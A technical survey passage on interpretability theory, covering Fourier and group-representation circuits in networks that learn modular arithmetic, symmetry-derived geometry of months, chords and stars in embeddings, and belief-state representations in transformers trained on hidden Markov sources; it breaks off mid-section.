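These five numbers and their addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. If we write the rule as a dot, (a · b) · c must equal a · (b · c). One member, here 0, must leave every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it, as 2 undoes 3. Groups that work like a clock are called cyclic. In some other groups, the order of combination matters. For example, six turns and flips fit an equilateral triangle back onto its own outline, and a turn followed by a flip usually leaves the corners in different places than doing the same flip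 first.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination. For addition modulo 5, we can use a rotation by 72a degrees for each number a. The rotations for 3 and 4 are 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504 degrees, the same as the 144-degree rotation for 2. Rotations by 144a degrees also work.

A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones that act separately. With real numbers, arithmetic modulo 5 has three irreducible representations: the two rotations and a trivial one that assigns the number 1 to everything. The triangle's group also has three. One is trivial, one assigns 1 to turns and −1 to flips, and one consists of the 2 × 2 matrices that move the triangle.

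Every representation is built from irreducible representations. For cyclic groups they lead to Fourier analysis, because a point that goes around a circle k times as a runs from 0 to 5 has coordinates cos(2πka/5) and sin(2πka/5). Any list of five numbers, one for each position on the clock, is the sum of a constant and waves of frequency k = 1 and k = 2. For other groups, a list with one number per member splits in the same way into one part for each irreducible representation.

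### Adding by rotation

Rotations give a way to add modulo 5. To test whether c is the sum of a and b, turn a point by a steps, then by b steps, then back by c steps. If c is right, the point returns to where it began. Writing d for a + b − c, we can score each candidate by cos(2πkd/5), summed over the frequencies 1 and 2:

- d = 0 (the right answer): 1 + 1 = 2
- d = 1 or 4: 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5
- d = 2 or 3: −0.809 + 0.309 = −0.5

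The wrong answers tie because the cosines for frequencies 1 and 2 add up to −½ whenever d is not 0. For any such d, the cosines for k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the horizontal positions of five evenly spaced points on a circle, so they add up to zero. The cosine for k = 0 is 1, so the other four add up to −1. Those four form two equal pairs, k = 1 with k = 4 and k = 2 with k = 3, so the cosines for k = 1 and k = 2 add up to half of that.

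A network can compute these scores from separate waves in a and b, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This requires multiplication, which a nonlinear function can do. For example, a neuron that squares its input turns p + q into p² + 2pq + q², which contains the product pq, and other neurons can cancel the squares.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found a trained network doing this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

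Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix that turns input numbers into vectors consisted almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies. The later layers made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these five reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one for each frequency k, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This sum had a lower loss on unseen pairs than the network did.

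Interpretability researchers then studied other groups. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) presents evidence that small networks trained to multiply two group elements represent each element by its matrices in some of the group's irreducible representations, then multiply those matrices. A candidate answer c gets a high score if multiplying the product by the matrix of c's inverse gives the identity. For cyclic groups, this procedure is rotation around a circle.

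### Deriving the waves

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons end up with waves, even though many other settings of the weights would add correctly. Each neuron has a list of input weights u for the first number, another list v for the second, and a list of output weights w. Given the numbers a and b, it adds (u_a + v_b)² × w_c to the score of candidate c. As the weight penalty shrinks towards zero, the best solution approaches the one with the largest margin, which here is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score for a fixed size of the weights.

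The argument has two steps, and the one about single neurons explains why each neuron uses one frequency. The task treats every pair of inputs alike, so Morwani and colleagues average the margin over all pairs. The average turns out to depend on the strength of each frequency in u, v and w. For each frequency the three strengths are multiplied together, and the products are added up. The size of the weights, on the other hand, depends on the squares of the strengths. If a neuron has the same strength x₁ at one frequency in all three lists, and x₂ at another, the problem is

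maximise x₁³ + x₂³ subject to x₁² + x₂² = 1

A neuron that uses one frequency scores 1, while a neuron split equally between two frequencies has x₁ = x₂ = 0.71 and scores 0.71.

The network as a whole uses every frequency because combining neurons of different frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. For addition modulo 5, if all the neurons use frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.309, a gap of 0.69. If the neurons are divided equally between the two frequencies, with the same total size, the right answer still scores 1 but every wrong answer scores −0.25, so the gap is 1.25. Any unequal division raises the score of some wrong answer and so narrows the gap.

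Morwani and colleagues proved that in every maximum-margin network for addition modulo a prime p with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency is used by at least one neuron. They also calculated the margin, with no adjustable numbers. When they trained such networks by gradient descent, the margin approached the calculated value, nearly all of each neuron's weight was at a single frequency, and every frequency was present. They proved a similar theorem for groups whose irreducible representations use real matrices, under a condition that holds for the permutations of up to five objects.

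Morwani and colleagues set out to explain structures that Nanda and colleagues and the work on other mathematical groups had already reported, so their theorem did not predict those structures before they were measured. They did add a reason for the structures by constructing a network that adds perfectly without them and showing that its margin is smaller. Nobody could have learned this by inspecting a network that uses waves.

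The theorem requires a network to use all 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113, whereas the transformer used five. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it covers only networks with squaring neurons, trained on every pair with an unusual penalty on the sum of the neurons' cubed weight lengths. When Morwani and colleagues used ordinary weight decay and ReLU neurons, about 90% of a typical neuron's power was at one frequency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks without attention use all the frequencies and transformers use far fewer, and changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task.

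### The order of learning

The margin describes the end of training. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) calculated the path training takes in networks that start with very small weights. While every neuron is tiny, the neurons barely affect the output or one another. Each one grows slowly while its weights turn towards the direction that would best reduce the current error. Growth speeds up as a neuron gets larger, so one neuron eventually outgrows the others and the loss drops sharply. The neurons that are still small then start to turn towards reducing the error that remains, so the loss falls in steps.

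For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number by shifting a fixed list of values, called the template, by that many places. They proved that neurons align with the strongest frequency in the template that the network has not yet learned. The lower bound on the time before the network learns a frequency grows as the inverse cube of that frequency's strength, so, other things being equal, the bound is eight times as long for a frequency half as strong.

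They tested this on addition modulo 20, with a template made of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Each wave adds its strength squared, divided by 20, to the starting loss, so the theory predicts that the loss starts at about 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The network learned the three waves in order of strength, and a simulation of the theory from the same starting weights followed the real training closely. This result meets the tests for a derivation better than the margin result does, because the theorist can change the template and predict how the order will change.

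Most experiments, including the one by Nanda and colleagues, represent a number by a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Every frequency has the same strength in such a list, so the symmetry calculation doesn't predict which ones the network learns first. That presumably depends on the random starting weights.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the calculation to any finite group and to sequences of k members. Networks learn one irreducible representation at a time, and with the single-1 coding, those with smaller matrices tend to come first. A representation by real n × n matrices gets the score

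n^(−(k−1)/2)

and the highest score wins. For the triangle, the representation that only distinguishes turns from flips always scores 1. The 2 × 2 matrices score 0.71 when the network has to combine two moves and about 0.04 when it has to combine ten. The network should therefore learn whether the result is a turn or a flip before it learns which one, and the preference should get stronger as the sequence gets longer. *A Toy Model of Universality* had proposed that networks learn small representations first, but experimenters had found it hard to detect. Marchetti and colleagues explain that the experiments used pairs, for which the effect is slight.

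Marchetti and colleagues also worked out how many neurons a two-layer network needs for perfect performance. In a cyclic group of five members, their construction needs 12 neurons to combine two numbers and 11,264 to combine ten. This exponential growth is unavoidable in general, and 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups of various sizes were consistent with it. A recurrent network, which reads one number at a time, can do the task with a width that does not depend on the length of the sequence. They prove that such a solution exists but not that training finds it, although some of the networks they trained had a similar structure.

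These theories describe networks that theorists chose because the mathematics is tractable. They assume squaring or similar activation functions, a squared-error loss, training on all the data at once and starting weights close to zero. Both theories also assume that the weights of a group of neurons start growing rapidly at the same time. Kunin and colleagues proved that their staircase matches gradient descent with infinitely small steps for a simpler type of network, but the general case is open. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, reach algebraic solutions differently, but they need the training dynamics to treat all directions in weight space alike. They acknowledge that this does not hold by default and would have to be built into the architecture.

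Even so, knowing the group can correct an interpretation. Transformers also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but interpreters who applied ordinary Fourier analysis found every frequency present and concluded that the network was using a different and less intelligible algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the muddle came from using the Fourier analysis for addition. The numbers 1 to 4 form a group under multiplication modulo 5, and each of them is a power of 2:

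1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2², 3 = 2³

Modulo 5, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents 3 and 2. The sum is 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Fourier analysis for this multiplicative group shows that the network's input vectors use only a few frequencies, that its neurons cluster by frequency, and that it adds exponents by rotation.

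### Months on a circle

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a group and made it the task. Nobody chooses a group for ordinary text, but language models still represent the months of the year on a circle and historical years along a rippled curve. Interpretability researchers found both shapes before anyone derived them mathematically. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a symmetry in the text itself, a regularity that constrains what the model learns.

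Their theory starts with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i the probability of word i. The normalised co-occurrence is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry of M is 0 if its two words occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. Karkada and colleagues had already shown that training such a model closely approximates choosing the word vectors whose dot products best match M in the available number of dimensions.

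The symmetry is that M depends only on the distance between two words along some scale. January and February should be related in the same way as November and December. A made-up example with the four seasons shows how this produces a shape. Suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Moving the origin to the average of the four vectors subtracts 0.45 from each dot product, leaving 0.55, −0.05 and −0.45. The following vectors have these dot products, up to rounding:

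- winter: (0.71, 0, 0.22)
- spring: (0, 0.71, −0.22)
- summer: (−0.71, 0, 0.22)
- autumn: (0, −0.71, −0.22)

The first two coordinates put the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order, though no square or circle is built into the calculation. The third alternates between high and low, which bends the square into a saddle.

The same thing happens with twelve months. When M depends only on the gap between months, each row of the matrix is the row above moved along by one place. Multiplying such a matrix by a wave gives the same wave, only larger or smaller, so the principal components of the vectors must be waves. They come in pairs of a cosine and a sine with the same number of cycles per year. The co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with the gap, and in that case the radius of the pair with n cycles is proportional to

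1 / √(1 + (πσn)²)

where σ measures how slowly the co-occurrence falls off, in half-years. The pair with one cycle has the largest radius, so a plot of the top two components shows a circle. Adding a third component, from the pair with two cycles, gives the saddle that researchers had compared to a Pringle.

Karkada and colleagues also solved the case of historical years, which do not wrap around, so the answer changes at the two ends. The components are still waves, but they need not complete a whole number of cycles, and the curve stays open. The slowest waves give the curve a broad bend, and the faster, weaker ones add ripples. The theory also implies that a linear formula can estimate the year from the vector, with an error that shrinks as the formula uses more components.

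### Testing the geometry

Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, a corpus of 2.72 billion words. They also recorded activations in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, using prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed an open, rippled curve, close to the calculated shapes. Karkada and colleagues also present a new prediction, that plotting any two components of the year vectors against each other should give the looping curves traced by two waves of different frequencies. The year vectors from Wikipedia gave these curves. The error in reading off the year also shrank at about the predicted rate.

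The theory has a free parameter, σ. Karkada and colleagues estimated it from the co-occurrences in the text, which is much better than fitting it to the vectors they were trying to predict. For a map of the 48 contiguous American states, however, they chose two numbers by eye, and the comparison is only qualitative.

The symmetry is approximate, and the shape changes where it fails. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles. The word "may" has other meanings, which distort the vector for the month, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when finding the principal components of the word vectors. They also usually mispredicted the overall size of the waves, though not their relative sizes. They attribute this to the simplifying assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text.

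Another experiment tested whether the circle comes only from months appearing near other months. Karkada and colleagues describe it as removing all the sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the statistics, setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. This should have eliminated the circle if that were the only cause. With vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the co-occurrences from before the edit.

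Their explanation is that the use of many other words also varies with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near December than August, and "beach" the reverse. If the time of year affects thousands of words, it produces a few very strong patterns in M, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely alters them. Karkada and colleagues proved this for an idealised vocabulary in the limit of many seasonal words. They then tested it by keeping only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. With the co-occurrences between months still deleted, the months again formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

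A derivation based only on the months would have correctly predicted the circle but wrongly predicted what would happen when the months' co-occurrences were removed. The wider account still held after the removal and predicted which words could rebuild the circle. Because the same information is spread over so many words, it is also harder to change the geometry of a single concept by editing the training text.

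### Bach's chords and the night sky

A calendar has the symmetry of a clock, but other sets of words can have other symmetries. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, considered groups that can map any word in a family to any other and that leave the co-occurrences unchanged when they act on both words of a pair. They proved that the coordinates of the word vectors are then entries of the matrices in the group's irreducible representations. The text determines only which representations are strongest. The circles of Karkada and colleagues are the special case where the group is cyclic.

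For the months, Storan and colleagues used a smaller sample of Wikipedia, with 17 million words. A table with one value for each gap between months accounted for 87% of the variation in the co-occurrences (R² = 0.87), so the symmetry was good but not exact. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual ones, where 1 is perfect agreement in direction. Shuffling the month names reduced this to 0.35 on average.

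Chords are a stricter test because the order of operations matters in their group. There are 24 major and minor triads, which are three-note chords, with one of each kind on each of the twelve notes. Transposing a triad moves all its notes up by the same amount, and inverting it reflects its pattern of notes so that major becomes minor. Together these moves form the same group as the turns and flips of a regular twelve-sided polygon.

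Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. A co-occurrence table that exactly obeys the symmetry accounted for 82.2% of the variation, using 19 free values where the full table has 300. Requiring symmetry under transposition alone gave 83.0% with 26 values. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to this fit.

In the strongest plane, the predicted and actual positions of the chords had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Moving a chord by one semitone turns it 150 degrees in this plane. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and together they form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. Other researchers had already found this circle in chord vectors from about 89,000 popular songs, so here too the derivation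 explained a shape that was already known.

The chords also formed this pattern in ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. This is weaker evidence because Storan and colleagues estimated the strengths of the representations from ChordBERT's own activations instead of deriving them, and they chose the layer because the pattern was strong there.

Their most telling result is about how language models represent the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported earlier in 2026 that large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, roughly as they appear from Earth, and asked whether word statistics could explain it. If how often two objects are mentioned together depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts that the models' coordinates for them are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on the surface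 of a ball. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates of a point on a sphere. The theory also predicts that five of degree 2 come next, varying faster across the sky, followed by seven of degree 3.

Storan and colleagues reanalysed the published activations and found degrees 1, 2 and 3, in that order, in five of the seven models. The sphere was only the slowest part of the pattern, much as the circle of months is the slowest pair of waves. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the degree 1 part matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled objects. For degree 2, the similarity was 0.73, against 0.17. The higher degrees follow from a theorem about symmetry, so in this case the derivation revealed structure that the earlier interpretation had missed.

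Symmetry predicts three components of degree 1 followed by five of degree 2, but in Mistral Large 2 the first four were mostly of degree 1 and the next four mostly of degree 2. Storan and colleagues attribute the extra component of degree 1 to a direction that separates stars from constellations. The angle between two objects accounted for only about half of the variation in how similar their activations were.

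Storan and colleagues also looked for the pattern in text, where it should begin according to the theory. They examined 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with position in the sky, about 131,000 words. The vectors from these books matched the true positions with a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. The degree-2 pattern was barely above chance. Choosing the books by this correlation made some degree of match more likely, as they partly acknowledge. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would give a pattern as clear as the one in the language model, and a model of that size may well have been trained on that much.

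### What the symmetry leaves out

The theorems of Karkada and colleagues and of Storan and colleagues apply to word-embedding models, which have one vector per word and learn only from pairs of words. A language model's activations depend on the whole text so far, and no one has yet proved that they must have the same geometry. Karkada and colleagues point to evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, which makes the agreement less surprising. But some features of Gemma's activations have other sources. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so years that end in the same digits have similar activations. The strongest component for the American states separates one-token names from two-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

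Context can also correct a distortion caused by the text statistics. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the names of the months without context, May was out of place on the circle in every layer. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, May moved towards its proper place over successive layers. A theory that gives each word one fixed vector cannot describe this shift.

Most words probably do not belong to a family with a neat symmetry. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because their symmetry could be measured, and they expect many other families to lack one. Karkada and colleagues note that hierarchical categories have a characteristic geometry in language models that their theory does not explain.

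The shape of a representation also doesn't show how the model uses it. A model that represents the months as a circle could find the month five months after November by rotating, as the small networks do, but the circle would be there even if no later layer rotated anything. Karkada and colleagues cite research on models that do use waves for arithmetic. One of the papers they cite, by Feucht and colleagues (2026), reports in its title that the language model Llama "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts". A circle of twelve months therefore doesn't imply that the model calculates in twelfths of a circle, and researchers still have to intervene on the network to find out which calculation it performs.

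## Can the rules of optimal prediction fix what a transformer represents?

The symmetry of word co-occurrences gives each month or chord a single position. For some artificial sources of text, the mathematics of prediction also gives how a representation should change from token to token. It specifies exactly which information about past tokens helps predict later ones. Researchers have trained small transformers on such sources and looked for that information in the activations.

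### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of tokens by moving randomly between states. An observer who knows all the probabilities but sees only the tokens has to infer the state. Much of the research uses a family of models called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the model moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits a token, most often A from state 1, B from state 2 and C from state 3. In the version used below, x is 0.15, so the model stays in the same state 70% of the time. Each state emits its most likely token with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2.

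The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. ("Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about a mind.) Before any tokens arrive, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Suppose that B comes next. The observer first allows for a possible jump, which makes the probability of state 1

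0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48

and leaves 0.26 for each of the other two. The observer then multiplies each probability by the chance that the state emits B:

0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096, 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.156, 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052

Dividing these by their total, 0.304, gives the new belief, (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). This is Bayes' rule. If B had come before A, the belief would be (0.51, 0.32, 0.17), so the order of the tokens matters.

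Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each token moves the point. Seeing A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it, and B and C map it onto two others. Each later token does the same to the triangles already there, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, with copies of the pattern inside copies.

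### Why a perfect predictor needs the belief state

Although training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, the model may need to represent more than the odds for that token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random digit.

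An observer who has seen only 01 knows that the random digit is next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An observer who has seen only 10 cannot tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a cycle, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. Suppose the next token is 0 in both cases. After 010, a new cycle is about to start, so the following token must be 0. After 100, the last 0 started a cycle, so the following token must be 1. A predictor that had stored only the odds for the next token would have stored the same thing in both cases, so it could not predict both of the following tokens correctly.

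It is a theorem that a recurrent network that predicts optimally must hold a belief state in its memory, meaning a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future. The network cannot reread its input, so anything it will need later has to be in memory now. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens again, so next-token training doesn't guarantee that its final activation is a belief state, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They prove that it must be one if the transformer also learns to predict its own next activation perfectly from the current one and the next token, which requires an extra training objective.

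Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesise that in ordinary transformers the belief state is present somewhere across the layers at each position. They looked for it as a linear function of the activations, but optimal prediction does not require that form either. Another researcher had set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted one of their test sources perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

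### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a Mess3 source. They then computed the exact belief state for every possible input and used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream that best matched those beliefs. When projected onto this plane, the activations closely reproduced the fractal formed by the belief states.

Shai and colleagues tested whether the regression, with so many free weights, might have produced a pattern that the network does not contain. When they fitted it to 20% of the inputs, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training. Unlike the circle of months, it was predicted before it was measured, and the theory had no adjustable parameters.

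The Mess3 fractal is a weaker test of the alternative account, in which a network represents only the odds for the next token. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that, in Mess3, one linear formula converts the belief into those odds and another converts the odds back. The fractal should therefore appear whether a network represents the belief or only the odds.

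A second source helps distinguish a network that represents belief states from one that represents only the odds for the next token. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. This source has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same odds for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between belief states in the network's representation. Distances between the exact beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between the next-token odds explained only 31%. No single layer contained this geometry, which appeared only when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. They argue that the last layer can drop any distinction that makes no difference to the next token. This is reasonable, but it means that the theory predicted what the network would represent without predicting where.

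### What attention can compute

Bayesian updating is sequential, since the belief after AB depends on the belief after A. An attention layer adds up its weighted value vectors in parallel, and each value vector depends only on the token it comes from. A single layer therefore can't carry out the exact calculation. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the nearest thing that it can do:

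constrained belief = 1/3 + sum over tokens of (state probability given that token alone − 1/3)

An observer learns less about the present state from an old token than from a recent one. One step of Mess3 turns a state's probability p into x + (1 − 3x)p, which multiplies its distance from 1/3 by 1 − 3x. A token's influence therefore shrinks to (1 − 3x)ⁿ of its original size after n steps. With x = 0.15, that is 0.55 after one step, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three.

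For the sequence AB, the constrained belief in state 2 is 1/3 + 0.267 − 0.55 × 0.133 = 0.53. The same method gives 0.35 for state 1 and 0.13 for state 3. These are quite close to the exact values, which are 0.51 for state 2, 0.32 for state 1 and 0.17 for state 3. The approximation gets worse in long runs. After many As in a row, the constrained belief in state 1 approaches 0.93, whereas the exact belief approaches 0.82, because adding up the contributions ignores what the observer had already learned from the earlier As.

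Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive all of this before looking. They first inspected a one-layer transformer that they had trained on Mess3 with x = 0.15. The vectors that its attention head wrote into the residual stream fell into three clusters, one for each token, and pointed to the corners of a triangle. The attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present, and they shrank with distance roughly as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. This suggested that the head was computing the constrained belief, and Piotrowski and colleagues then took that as an assumption and derived its consequences:

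- Moving one position further from a token multiplies the attention to it by 1 − 3x.
- The value vectors for the same token, as the head writes them, are parallel. Each one's length is inversely proportional to the attention that the next position pays to it.
- The vectors that enter the attention layer are parallel to the ones that it writes.

The trained network closely matched these relations, except that the vectors entering at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Piotrowski and colleagues say they do not yet understand why. The pattern produced by the attention layer also fit the constrained beliefs and differed visibly from the fractal of exact beliefs.

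The theory explains the decay of attention, which had already been observed, but it also has a consequence for a different kind of source. If x is above 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and evidence for a state turns into evidence against it one step later. At x = 0.5, for example, the source always leaves its current state. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot represent this alternation, but two heads that write opposite vectors can. As the derivation implies, networks with one head learned a distorted geometry at x = 0.5 and predicted worse than networks with two heads, which learned the right geometry. The attention patterns of the two heads combined to give the calculated alternation.

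The theory explains less about the rest of the network. After the attention layer, a feedforward layer, which handles each position separately, turns the constrained pattern into something close to the exact fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues can calculate both patterns but not how the network gets from one to the other. The constrained beliefs matched best when the probability of a state's usual token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match worsened gradually outside that range.

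Even with several layers, a transformer of finite size may never reach the exact beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error in the representation of beliefs kept falling smoothly. But in one run of 100 million steps, it stopped falling after about 30 million, rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network passed close to the Bayesian representation while converging on a different one nearby. After seeing the error rise, Farrugia-Roberts devised a simple model of this idea, which correctly predicted that the error would level off but does not fit the measured curve in detail.

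### Ten dimensions or 242

Real text depends on many things at once, such as the topic, the speaker and the grammar of the sentence. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using a source made of five smaller ones running in parallel. Each of the five has a three-dimensional hidden state and emits its own symbol at every step. The network sees each combination of symbols as a single token, one of 432 possible, and nothing in the token indicates that it has five parts.

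A transformer can represent the beliefs in two ways. A joint representation has a coordinate for every combination of hidden states, which gives 3⁵ = 243 coordinates but only 242 dimensions, because the probabilities must sum to 1. A factored representation keeps the five beliefs in separate, perpendicular subspaces of two dimensions each, for a total of 10.

If the parts are independent, the factored form loses no information. Suppose there are two parts with two states each, and the probability of state 1 is 0.8 for one part and 0.6 for the other. The four joint probabilities, 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, can be calculated from 0.8 and 0.6. Both representations therefore allow perfect prediction. The theory of optimal prediction gives the exact dimensions and shapes of both, but it cannot determine which one a transformer will use, so that had to be found by experiment.

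Shai and colleagues counted the principal components needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. The joint representation would need 135 and the factored one 10. The transformer's count fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11. The network in their main experiment had a residual stream of only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but a larger network with 480 dimensions, which is a fairer test, gave similar results. The five subspaces were also nearly perpendicular, and the separation into parts was already visible in the token embeddings, before the first layer.

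The factored form can still lose no information when the parts influence one another, as long as they become independent once the observer knows the token. When Shai and colleagues tested a chain of this kind, in which each part depended on the ones before it, the network again represented the beliefs separately.

They then broke the condition by sometimes replacing the token with a random one. In the earlier example of two parts with two states each, all combinations equally likely, this could mean that a token gives both states correctly half the time and is random otherwise. After the token "1 and 1", the probability that both parts are in state 1 is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Each part separately has a 0.75 probability of being in state 1, so if the parts were independent, the joint probability would be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The parts are correlated because the token was either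 right about both or uninformative about both, and separate beliefs about each part cannot represent that correlation.

At every noise level, the activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though the best representation uses more dimensions whenever there is noise. With 20% random tokens they stayed near 10, but with more noise they expanded later in training as the network recovered the missing information. Shai and colleagues call this an inductive bias towards factoring. It doesn't follow from optimal prediction, since the factored form predicts worse here. An explicit penalty on the weights can't account for it either, since they trained without weight decay. Explaining it would require a theory of the path that training takes, as explaining neural collapse in VGG networks seems to.

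### Quantum sources and interacting agents

Some sources have a smaller description than any hidden Markov model. For example, repeatedly measuring a single quantum bit can generate random sequences that a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to generate. The belief about such a bit is a point inside a ball, whereas the classical belief is a point in a triangle. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on a source of this kind, and on another that no finite quantum system can generate. In both cases the activations matched the belief geometry of the smaller description much better than the best classical approximation that looks back three tokens. Networks with random weights did not show this. Networks running on ordinary computers can represent these beliefs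 because activations are real-valued vectors, which need not represent probabilities of separate states.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the factored theory to agents that react to one another, such as players in a game of telephone. Each agent in their simulation has three memory states and three possible actions. A joint belief about five agents could vary in 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, and separate beliefs need 40. With three to five agents, the trained networks matched the separate form to within one principal component. (This way of counting would miss anything stored in superposition, in directions that overlap.)

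In an experiment with two agents, Ehrlich and colleagues also took the part of the network's activation that represented one agent's state and replaced it with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the substituted belief. Some other pairs of agents were much harder to steer in this way.

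Hiding one agent's actions from the training data should force a network to use more dimensions, because the remaining beliefs no longer separate. For one set of simulated agents, the exact beliefs needed 8 dimensions when everything was visible and about 22 when one agent's actions were hidden. The networks used more than this, averaging 16 and 27, but the count rose as predicted in all ten comparisons. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of sequences can be described as two agents in feedback, so the description is informative only when the agents are small.

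### Sequences that the network never saw

Predicting the training data perfectly does not determine how a model behaves on other data. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) state explicitly that the theory makes no prediction about held-out sequences, and they designed an experiment around this gap.

The source emits a cause and two of its effects in random order, and each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, seeing one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause matches it, and seeing two effects that agree gives 16 to 1. There were three such families of cause and effects, each with its own tokens and probability. In one family, training never required the network to predict the cause after seeing both effects.

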